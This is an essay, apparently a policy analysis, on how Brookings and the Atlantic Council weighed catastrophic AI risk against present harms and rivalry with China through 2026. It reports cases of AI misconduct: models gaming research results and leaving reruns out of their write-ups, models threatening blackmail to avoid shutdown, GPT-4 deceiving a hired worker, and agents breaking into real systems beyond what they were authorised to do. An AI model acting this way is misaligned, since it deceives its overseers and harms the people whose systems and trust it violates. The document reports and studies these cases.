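Five months later, in late April, after Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model, Kempe wrote in his Atlantic Council column that Mythos, not the war around Iran, was the most consequential geopolitical warning signal of the moment. The model could reportedly exploit thousands of unknown flaws in the software that runs banks, communications and water systems. Kempe argued that governments know how to analyse a war and limit its escalation, but have no established way to do the same for AI. He also reported that central bankers and finance officials visiting the council that month raised Mythos in private as often as slow growth, energy prices or debt.

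Kempe then listed four "generational risks": the weaponisation of biology, the erosion of truth by synthetic media, the concentration of power in a few countries or companies, and the loss of jobs faster than people can adapt. Biological weapons clearly count as a catastrophic risk, and an extreme concentration of power might. Synthetic media and job losses are familiar present harms. The list does not include loss of control over AI itself. Kempe worried more about what "super-empowered evildoers" might do with systems like Mythos than about what such a system might do on its own.

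He still saw AI partly as a competition. He expected the advantage in cyberspace and on the battlefield to go to whoever exploited AI first, and he thought China would face less public resistance than the United States. In November he had taken the race for granted, but in April he asked whether the United States and its partners should treat AI as a race "to be won at any cost" or as a force that required new rules, international cooperation and perhaps new institutions. He clearly preferred the second. He noted that it had taken two world wars to produce the United Nations, NATO and the Bretton Woods financial institutions, and that AI might not allow that much time. He did not say what the new institutions should do, whether they should test models, or who would have to obey them.

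Brookings' best-known AI scholars were still mostly discussing present harms that June. *Understanding Pope Leo's AI encyclical* (2026) was a podcast about *Magnifica Humanitas*, the pope's letter on protecting the human person in the age of AI. Nicol Turner Lee welcomed the letter as support for Brookings' existing work on civil rights, surveillance and lost jobs. She called AI "extractive" because it takes people's data and leaves them with little say over the result, and gave the example of algorithms that decide who gets credit. She also said that AI could destroy the world as we know it, but she meant that it could divide people and make them subjects of the technology, not that it could cause human extinction. The podcast covered Anthropic's part in the launch of the letter while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, but did not mention Mythos.

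Frontier models came up because, about twenty minutes before the recording, the White House had issued an executive order setting up voluntary government testing of such models before release. Elham Tabassi, who directs Brookings' AI initiative, doubted that a voluntary scheme had "any teeth" to stop a release. Turner Lee agreed that somebody should test models that people could turn into weapons, but she raised a problem that advocates of testing often overlook. If only the government oversees these systems, it could use them for surveillance, including of people it does not regard as part of American society. Her argument addressed how to handle dangerous models and drew on her long work on discrimination. But the discussion took only a few minutes, and neither scholar discussed how likely a catastrophe was.

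Tabassi also complained that talk of "winning the race" dominated the American debate. Some of her colleagues had doubts about the race too. The same month, Brookings' China center released *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, a podcast in which Ryan Hass, Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman compared the two countries' strategies.

### September and October 2026: the question moves to the front

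In September, warnings from people inside the leading laboratories put the risk of human extinction from AI in the news. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traced the alarm to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for laboratories and governments to pace the development of frontier AI. Franzen was more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

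By September 14, six days after Coxon resigned, the Atlantic Council had published its experts' reactions in *What the proposed AI slowdown means* (2026). The experts assessed what the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had just committed to, the state of the technology and what the editors called "the risk to the human race". The full title listed the consequences for the United States, China and "humanity at large", in that order. It still covered the council's usual subject, great-power competition, but now also raised extinction.

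Brookings published at least four pieces that month:

| Piece | Who took part | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Is the AI existential threat real* | Scholars from across Brookings | The risks, and the regulation needed to prevent them |
| *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* | Elham Tabassi, Kyle Chan, Thomas Wright | Runaway AI, regulation and rivalry with China |
| *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them* | Darrell West, Tom Wheeler, Bill Galston | Current proposals on AI safety |
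| *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* | Tom Wheeler | Efforts to regulate frontier AI |

Brookings' round-up, *Is the AI existential threat real* (2026), is the most telling of these because of its breadth. In 2023, one nonresident fellow and one center in Economic Studies had brought extinction risk to Brookings. By 2026, the editors treated it as a question for the whole institution.

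The podcasts brought in scholars whose earlier work had centred on other dangers. West, who had written with Allen in 2020 that there was little reason to fear AI if ordinary safeguards were in place, hosted Brookings' *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them* (2026). Hosting the episode does not mean he had changed his mind. The producers included all three frames in their summary of Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), where they asked whether existential fears were "overshadowing immediate threats" and ended with the technology race between the United States and China. Present harms and great-power competition, the older priorities, had become objections that any discussion of catastrophic risk had to answer.

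The clearest policy positions came from Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler (2026) addressed the need to make AI laboratories decide in the public interest. President Trump then announced an accord with AI companies that he called morally binding. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objected in October that the accord let the companies define the scope of their own oversight. In 2023, Thierer had told a Brookings audience that voluntary commitments would accomplish much because companies make them under threat of something worse. Wheeler's objection implies that this threat would need rules that the companies do not write to be credible.

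### How far each institution moved

The table gives the earliest clear example found of each kind of change. Earlier examples may exist, and none of those listed is a typical publication.

| Kind of change | Brookings | Atlantic Council |
|---|---|---|
| Authors mention catastrophic risk from AI | 2020, in West and Allen's chapter on human control | April 2026, in Kempe's column on Mythos |
| Authors or guests argue about it | May 2022 on alignment, September 2023 on extinction | April 2026 on misuse, September 2026 on the risk to humanity |
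| It shapes recommendations | September 2023, in the proposals of Korinek and his guests | April 2026, only as a general call for new rules and institutions |

Wheeler's articles are the hardest to classify, because he had argued for years that government should supervise large technology companies more closely. They concern frontier AI and recommend binding oversight, which looks like the deepest kind of change, but even someone who thought extinction impossible could object to companies writing their own rules. The register that Hadfield described in 2023 is a clearer example, because it applied only to the largest models and was meant to find out what they could do. A Brookings article co-written by Mark MacCarthy, a nonresident fellow at its Center for Technology Innovation, may be another example, depending on which risks it treats as urgent. It discusses how the United States and China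 could cooperate against urgent AI risks, an idea MacCarthy also discussed on the German Marshall Fund's *Prospects for US-China Cooperation to Reduce AI Risks*.

At the Atlantic Council, the change came late and from its president, Kempe. His column shows that a catastrophic danger could change the question he asked about AI. That danger had not yet displaced the council's main commitment, since the primary goal of its AI commission was still American and allied leadership in the technology.

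## The case that present harms deserved priority

If Brookings' authors judged the risks well, that alone explains why they took up catastrophic risk late. They could argue that harms such as discrimination already had victims, evidence and legal remedies, while leading researchers disputed forecasts of catastrophe. This defence fits Brookings better than the Atlantic Council, whose authors wrote more about Chinese power than about biased software.

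### Victims, evidence and law

Existing law lets officials act on many present harms. A 1967 statute bars American employers from rejecting older applicants because of their age, whether a manager or a program makes the decision. In August 2023 iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a suit brought under that law by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency. The commission had accused the company of using software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, turning away more than 200 applicants. Discrimination subtler than a fixed age cutoff is harder to prove, which is one reason to update civil rights law, as Turner Lee and her co-authors proposed. Even so, no agency could have brought a similar case over a system that did not yet exist.

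Soon after the extinction statement, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* built this contrast into an argument about priorities. Its four authors were Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and three researchers at universities in Montreal, including Richards. They accepted that a superintelligent system could in principle wipe out humanity and wanted some research on the danger to continue, but they opposed making the risk a global priority. Governments pass only so many laws a year, they argued, and regulators who prepare for a hypothetical machine have less time for surveillance, disinformation and lost jobs. They compared the risk to an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but is so unlikely that societies spend little on it.

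They also expected plenty of warning. A hostile AI would depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres until mining, shipping, manufacturing and construction could all run without people. At each step towards such an economy, people could notice the growing danger and stop.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) thought this was right about decisions people make before they build a superintelligence. They found it much less convincing about later decisions, because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets or persuade people to do its physical work. The earlier checkpoints help only if people can tell when they have reached one, and that has become more difficult. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model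 capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

Richards and colleagues likened the case for acting on a small chance of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. The comparison works only if the chance of extinction is tiny. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction at 5 per cent. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object that such figures, unlike the odds of a coin toss, are personal judgements about something unprecedented.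 They are right, but foreign-policy scholars rely on the same kind of judgement to estimate the chance of a war over Taiwan.

The people warning about AI risk did not always help their case. Amodei, who heads Anthropic and takes the risk seriously himself, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Some critics were no more careful, and CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* treated the warnings as false.

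### The Brookings essay of July 2025

The fullest version of this defence from either institution is the essay that Brookings published in July 2025, *Are AI existential risks real*, which ends with a disclosure that Meta is a donor. The author argued in four steps:

1. Progress from scaling had slowed. Scaling means making models more capable by giving them more data, more computing power and larger networks.
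2. Most AI researchers doubted that scaling would produce general intelligence, at or above the human level.
3. AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps on their own, were nowhere near able to do AI research. They could not soon improve themselves into superintelligence.
4. So there was plenty of time to make advanced AI safe, and policymakers should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms.

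The first step, that AI progress was slowing, had real support. OpenAI had meant a new model to be GPT-5 but released it as GPT-4.5, a "modest" improvement that still made up answers about 37 per cent of the time. Its newest reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made things up more often than their predecessors. A capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI also fits a slowdown, at least for models without that kind of reasoning. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126.2 and GPT-4o, from May 2024, scores 128.8, a gain well within the margin of error.

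The author acknowledged that reasoning models had brought some gains, but only in science, mathematics, logic and coding. The essay understated the importance of this exception. AI research consists largely of mathematics and coding, so progress in those fields alone could speed up AI development.

For the second step, the author cited a survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The association listed what models still lacked, including long-term planning, memory, causal reasoning and the ability to keep learning after training. But the question covered only one route to general intelligence. A researcher could doubt that scaling was enough and still expect someone to develop the missing abilities within ten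 years. The essay mentioned one possible way to do this, David Silver and Richard Sutton's proposal to train agents on their own experience of the world.

Two other authorities cited in the essay made stronger claims. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had written with Jacob Browning that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that general intelligence requires sentience, which language models lack. She may be right about what general intelligence means, but a system would not need sentience to design a virus or break into a bank.

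The third step was the weakest even then. The author wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that agents were close to doing AI research at the level of a human technician, but METR had published some evidence in November 2024. It gave agents and human experts the same seven AI research-engineering tasks. With two hours for each task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts, but the experts scored higher when both had more time. The test showed that agents could compete with skilled people on short pieces of the work, though it did not show that they could replace researchers.

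The think tank Carnegie had also published a warning about the limits the essay relied on. In *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, Karnofsky (2025) argued that AI no longer had stable, well-understood limitations and that risks that had not yet appeared could emerge quickly.

Whether there is "plenty of time" also depends on how long the safety work will take, which the author did not estimate. Brauner and Chan had argued in 2023 that even two decades would be a short time to build worldwide rules for AI. If they were right, a distant danger could still justify starting early.

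The author conceded that alignment was a major unsolved problem and thought that developing general intelligence before making progress on it would be "extremely risky". The examples included an agent that drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing a boat race, and GPT-4, which pretended to be visually impaired so that a hired worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Anthropic had also reported that, in tests, its newest models sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut them down. The author described AI systems as tools without purposes of their own, but accepted that a very capable tool pursuing a badly specified goal might fight the people who tried to stop it.

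So the author and Nick Bostrom largely agreed about how a catastrophe could happen, but disagreed about whether it was close enough to matter to policymakers now. The essay's advice therefore depended on its forecast. If general intelligence was near, the essay's own premises implied that urgent action was needed.

### The forecasts against 2026

By late 2026, agents were doing some of the work that the author had thought they couldn't do. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, which is close to a technician's job, but failed three times in four at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI's researchers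 evidently found the help worth paying for, since the heaviest users ran up bills of $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

These figures do not mean that agents can do nearly half of AI research. Researchers probably hand over the tasks they expect agents to manage, and a few hours' work is a small part of a project that may take months.

The Brookings author's doubts held up better when Epoch AI tested models on a whole project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked two models to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's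 gain on a generous reading, but only 15 per cent once Epoch allowed for how much the model's technique slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 found nothing useful.

The models also misled their examiners. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left its repeats out of its write-up. Newer models with prior knowledge of the human method still failed to match it. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research, although progress had been "exceptionally fast".

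The experiment therefore supports both the author's view that agents could not yet do research on their own and the author's worry about alignment. Having to check every result for this kind of cheating reduces what a researcher gains from an agent's speed, but an organisation that skips the checks may build its next model on false results.

Other evidence points towards faster progress than the essay expected. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. Anthropic stressed in June 2026 that no system could yet design its own successor without human help, but added that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". One of the abilities the association listed as missing has also begun to appear. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three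 recent models were the first to improve substantially over ten rounds of a board game. But The Decoder noted around the release of GPT-5.5 that a growing number of researchers regard language models as a dead end, so the second step of the argument remains in dispute.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not share the author's confidence about how much time there was. In September 2026 he called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. He may overrate his company's technology, but both measures would limit what OpenAI could do, so his warning is hard to dismiss as advertising.

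The incidents of 2026 tested another of the essay's assumptions, that harm from misaligned systems would stay within particular domains until AI became generally intelligent. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but the tests were misconfigured and connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

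In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

These cases make it harder to divide AI's risks into present and future ones. The Medicare breach threatened privacy, which Brookings had studied for years, and it also involved an agent going where nobody had authorised it to go. Still, none of the cases came close to a catastrophe, and a sceptic could fairly call them all ordinary security failures. Human error made the incidents in Anthropic's tests possible.

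In 2023 a think tank could reasonably have put present harms first. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI, had just left Google to warn about the technology, while LeCun thought such fears misplaced, and nobody could settle the matter by pointing to an incident. Still, their disagreement was a better reason to study the question than to leave it to others. The same priority was still defensible in July 2025, since people were still being harmed, but the evidence did not justify the confidence that there was plenty of time. That confidence has held up badly since. The narrower claim that AI cannot yet run a research programme by itself was still correct in October 2026.

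### Whether talk of extinction distracts

Some critics go further and argue that talk of extinction is itself harmful because it draws attention away from damage AI is already doing. If that were true, Brookings' authors would have had a good reason to avoid the subject even if they thought the danger was real.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers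 used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms. A negative number would suggest that the headlines distracted people from those harms. The figures in brackets are p-values, corrected for the large number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a result with a p-value below 0.05 as unlikely to be chance.

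| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one of the six results suggests that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. The one clear result suggests the opposite, because the extinction headlines in February made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm as well. In every group in June, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

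Other research suggests that warnings of extinction do not easily distract the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argued that warnings of extinction had failed to mobilise the public, while threats to jobs, relationships and mental health raised public concern about AI.

Hoes and Gilardi measured people's opinions shortly after they saw a few headlines. Participants could give every harm the highest rating, but a legislative committee cannot use the same hour for hearings on two subjects. Similarly, the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, agendas and regulators' attention.

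Swoboda and colleagues examined the claim about institutions. In their reconstruction, critics say that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.

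They asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it and whether it would draw attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, for example, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives had dominated policy debates in other industries too, and tobacco companies had done so by playing down risks. They also cited California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. They concluded that the distraction argument was largely unsupported, though they granted that some trade-offs were possible.

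One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so the argument deserves a careful check. The Californian example is weaker than it looks. Newsom vetoed the bill, but legislators had already spent months on it, and if the concern is attention, a failed bill can take up as much of it as a successful one.

Legislators' time is scarce, as Ted Lieu found with his bill on facial recognition. Müller and Spielkamp also describe how outside money could influence what Congress works on. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement gave people worried about catastrophe access to an important office, but it does not show that the office then neglected privacy or discrimination.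 Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) note in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the two sides dispute even whether catastrophic risk receives a disproportionate share of resources.

Britain's House of Lords also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not divert policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords committee did not rule out a catastrophe, and noted that nobody had indicators that would give early warning of one.

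The best evidence for a real conflict comes from specific rules. Richards and colleagues pointed out that a ban on releasing powerful models openly might help keep a dangerous system under control, but could also make AI less transparent and protect the largest companies from competition. A legislator would have to choose between those aims however much time Congress had. Independent audits don't require that choice because they help with both kinds of risk.

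## The case that rivalry with China is the larger danger

People who fear a Chinese lead in AI more than they fear AI itself can still take the other dangers seriously. They argue that AI will strengthen whichever country leads in it, that this country will shape the technology for everyone else, and that if it is authoritarian, the rest of the world would struggle to undo its choices. If they are right, an American think tank could reasonably treat falling behind as the gravest risk. This defence fits the Atlantic Council better than Brookings, where some of the China scholars doubt that there is a race.

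### What the leader would gain

Military advantage is the simplest part of the argument. The first country to build a model like Mythos could attack its rivals' banks and power grids before anyone had repaired the flaws in their software. Even Kyle Chan, a Brookings China scholar who dislikes talk of a race, said on Brookings' June 2026 podcast on the subject that it would be bad for the United States if China had such a model first and tried it out on American defences.

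The leader might also set the technical standards everyone else must use. In a November 2025 Atlantic Council column, Frederick Kempe compared AI with the early internet. He argued that the designers of the internet's core protocols favoured openness and free speech, and that their choices shaped two generations of life online. He feared that AI would become a tool of autocratic control if the United States and its allies lost. On the Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman, a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings who handled technology policy in the Obama White House, cited 5G as a more recent precedent. He said the United States built plenty of 5G networks, but its national security officials despaired because the country relied on hardware made elsewhere.

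Political values are the third supposed gain. In April 2023 Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, reminded a Senate subcommittee that China required generative models to display "socialist characteristics", as Fox News reported. He did not want models built under such rules to become the world's standard.

Kempe's comparison with the internet does not fully support his argument. China adopted the same open protocols as everyone else and built a censored internet on top of them, so a country can use another's standards without taking on its values. Sankar's worry is more specific to AI, because developers can train a model to avoid a subject, and it will avoid that subject wherever people use it. But many Chinese developers let users download their models, which users can then retrain.

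### The Atlantic Council's commission

The council's GeoTech Commission on AI worked from October 2025 to June 2026. Kempe, who was a member, wrote that it would help the United States to keep its "technological preeminence". The commission, most of whose members came from technology companies, studied innovation, talent, governance, supply chains, energy and alliances. It set out seven imperatives in the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026):

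1. Americans must trust AI and feel optimistic about it, or the country cannot compete.
2. Spreading AI through the economy matters as much as inventing better models.
3. New models have changed global security, and government and industry must prepare for the consequences together.
4. The government should manage chips, energy, skills and data as one system, because the weakest part holds back the rest.
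5. American strength grows with the number and ability of its allies.
6. A national strategy has to outlast any one administration.
7. A national scorecard should track whether the strategy is working.

Most of the recommendations would help the country build or use more AI. The commission wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research to double each year until it reached $32 billion. It also wanted a visa for AI experts, new power lines and more chip packaging at home.

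The frame is clearest in the chapter on governance, where the Atlantic Council commission found that AI's geopolitical importance puts national security and international competitiveness at the centre of federal AI strategy. It therefore recommended joint infrastructure with allies, coordinated export controls and shared testing of AI for defence. The commission also called for a federal framework of mandatory and voluntary standards that would sort AI uses by risk and have companies report incidents. Its main reasons for this framework were to avoid a patchwork of state laws and keep the public's trust.

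### What the commission wrote about catastrophe

Outside the scorecard's indicator tables, the Atlantic Council report uses the word "existential" once, in a list of things that could turn Americans against AI, along with lost jobs, harm to children and higher energy bills. The existential risks it describes are "catastrophic or uncontrolled forms of warfare". The commission called these concerns real and said policymakers should manage them.

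"Catastrophic" occurs twice more, once about an adversary getting powerful cyber capabilities first and once about power cuts at data centres, which the authors thought might not be catastrophic. "Loss of control" does not occur. "Superintelligence" occurs once, in a complaint that Americans talk too much about the race to build it and too little about using existing AI. The authors often wrote "alignment", but meant agreement among governments, agencies and companies, not the alignment of AI systems.

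Counting words can mislead, because the commission sometimes discussed a danger under another name. It devoted a paragraph to the risks of frontier models, including help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It praised the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had evaluated frontier models more than 40 times. In the chapter on allies, it warned that AI agents could undermine human control more than earlier systems had. It also asked what would happen to mutual-defence agreements if machines made life-and-death decisions faster than allied governments could consult one another.

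The commission therefore knew about the main catastrophic risks. But it did not discuss how likely they were or how people might lose control of a system, and it did not specify when a developer should hold back a dangerous model. It mostly turned such dangers into reasons for American leadership:

| Danger | Why it worries people who fear a catastrophe | Why it worried the commission | The commission's remedy |
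|---|---|---|---|
| A model that is very good at breaking into software | Criminals, or the model itself, could bring down essential services | An adversary might get one first | Keep the American lead, to buy time for repairs |
| A serious failure of an AI system | It could kill a great many people | The public could lose trust, which would set the industry back by years | Safety testing, independent assurance and common standards |
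| Agents that act with little supervision | People might be unable to stop them | Allies are anxious, and hostile states will export their own rules if Washington does not lead | International standards developed under American leadership |

There is a real safety argument for keeping the lead, which is that it gives defenders time. If an American company discovers a dangerous capability first, it can warn the owners of vulnerable software before attackers have the same tool. But defenders have to use that time well, and the Atlantic Council commission itself described them as badly prepared. The government had dissolved the board that investigated major cyber incidents, and the federal cybersecurity agency and the national database of software flaws had backlogs and funding problems. A lead also gives no protection against dangers from the leading model itself.

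The argument from trust gives even a senator who thinks extinction is science fiction a reason to vote for independent testing, because a disaster would hurt American companies. But trust is a poor measure of safety. The commission reported that between 79 and 84 per cent of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand were excited about AI products, compared with 38 per cent of Americans, and it treated the gap as an American weakness. Public enthusiasm does not make Chinese systems safer. A hidden fault, such as a model behaving well only when it is tested, would not reduce trust until something went wrong.

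### Whether a pause would hand China the lead

This reasoning is best known as an argument against pausing AI development. At a Senate hearing in April 2023, about a month after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, all three expert witnesses opposed a pause, according to Fox News. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, thought negotiating a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible". Sankar did not want to give up America's early advantage. Josh Lospinoso, who ran the defence technology company Shift5, expected adversaries to keep developing AI while the United States lost its influence over ethics and norms. None of them worked for Brookings or the Atlantic Council, but Brookings discussed the same worry in its September 2026 podcast on slowing down AI.

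The argument depends on several claims about China, the first being that it would not stop. Matheny's doubts about verification have some force. Inspectors could look for the chips and electricity that a large training run needs, but developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power, which makes the training easier to hide. American chip controls give Chinese developers an extra reason to use less. Despite his doubts, Matheny still supported regulation, and at the same hearing he proposed licences for new models, limits on open models that people could misuse, and tight export restrictions.

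The argument also requires China to be close enough to overtake the United States during a pause. In July 2023, Samm Sacks estimated that China was two to three years behind. If that was right, a six-month American pause would have left the United States at least eighteen months ahead. By June 2026, the estimates Edelman mentioned on the Brookings podcast were three, six and eighteen months. A six-month pause would put the United States three months behind if its lead were three months, but would leave it a year ahead if its lead were eighteen. The argument was therefore weaker when the senators heard it than it is now.

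A pause in America might also slow China, but this arithmetic assumes that Chinese laboratories would advance at the same speed regardless. Chan noted that many Chinese developers like to use Anthropic's Claude, and some of them probably learn from American models.

Washington makes other choices that affect the lead. The Atlantic Council commission noted that the government approved licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chips to China in early 2026. Chan thought restricting such chips slowed Chinese training in the short term, though it also pushed China to build its own chip industry. By approving the sales, the government decided it could risk part of its lead for a commercial benefit. It could do the same for safety.

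The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have left factories and hospitals free to adopt existing models. The commission believed that such adoption mattered as much as invention. China wants AI to reach 70 per cent of its economy by 2027, while in the United States only 13 per cent of manufacturing and 8 per cent of transportation used it. If the commission was right, much of the competition would continue during a pause, and the United States could use the time to catch up on adoption.

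The hardest claim to test is that a Chinese lead would be worse than the accidents a pause might prevent. Neither Kempe nor the commission showed this, because neither estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe. Someone who rates the chance of extinction as highly as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic does has reason to accept a considerable Chinese advantage if that would reduce the risk, while someone who puts the chance near zero does not. Their disagreement is mainly about AI, so better information about China would not settle it.

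### Criticism of the race

Chan argued on the Brookings podcast that the United States and China have different goals for AI. American laboratories are competing with one another to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he cited estimates that American companies would spend a trillion dollars or more on computing infrastructure in the following year. Chinese leaders are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", he said. They take AI very seriously, but mostly want to use it in manufacturing, education, medicine and government services, as they did with computers and the internet. He expected the United States to stay ahead in software and China to innovate faster in robots and self-driving vehicles.

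If Chan is right, a gain for one country need not be a loss for the other. But the two countries' goals are not entirely different. In January 2025 Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, told a Brookings audience that Chinese experts were fiercely debating whether general intelligence was near. A government that wants AI widely used also has good reason to want more capable AI. And Chan's criticism applies more to the Trump administration, whose interior secretary, Doug Burgum, spoke of an "AI arms race", than to the Atlantic Council's commission. The commission had also concluded that adoption mattered and that Americans were too preoccupied with general intelligence. It still wanted the United States to lead, but had a broader idea of what leading meant.

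Edelman thought American officials mostly used the race to justify policies they had already chosen. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center, gave two examples: the administration's drive to produce more energy and its wish to limit regulation of AI companies. Edelman also thought the idea of a race was more deeply rooted in Chinese policy than in American policy. That makes the problem harder to fix, because American officials could stop talking about a race and still face a rival that believed in one.

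Other critics think that talk of a race makes AI more dangerous. Chris Meserole, the former head of Brookings' AI initiative, explained in *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (Brookings, 2025) that if each side believes the other does not understand how AI can fail, it will expect the other to rush ahead without safeguards and be tempted to skip its own. Xiao argued in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, that when governments treat every advance as a gain for one side only, safety cooperation becomes politically difficult just when they need it most. She added that a government might mistake a malfunction for an attack.

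On the Brookings podcast, Edelman gave an example of such a mistake. An anti-aircraft system that uses some AI shoots down a plane, nobody can explain why, and the two governments have less time to talk before responding than they once had. He noted one reason for optimism. Fifteen years earlier, people had predicted that cyberattacks would force leaders to decide at the speed of computer networks, but the United States had mostly kept the ability to respond when and how it chose.

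Xiao works for a Chinese university and urged change more strongly on Washington than on Beijing, so readers may want to allow for possible bias. But Meserole, an American, described much the same danger. Both gave plausible reasons to think rivalry weakens safety, though neither identified a developer or army that had dropped a safeguard because of rhetoric about an AI race.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

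The Atlantic Council commission wanted Washington to work on AI safety with allies and partners but did not propose talks with China. In a passage about countering Chinese influence, it cited the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons as a model of countries uniting behind American leadership. But the Soviet Union, America's main rival, helped draft that treaty and signed it, so the treaty is at least as good an argument for negotiating with China.

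In October 2019, Brookings began a Track II dialogue, a series of regular unofficial talks, about AI and national security with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. The two teams had met eleven times by January 2025, when members of both described the talks in a Brookings webinar. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the meetings, which took place in neutral countries.

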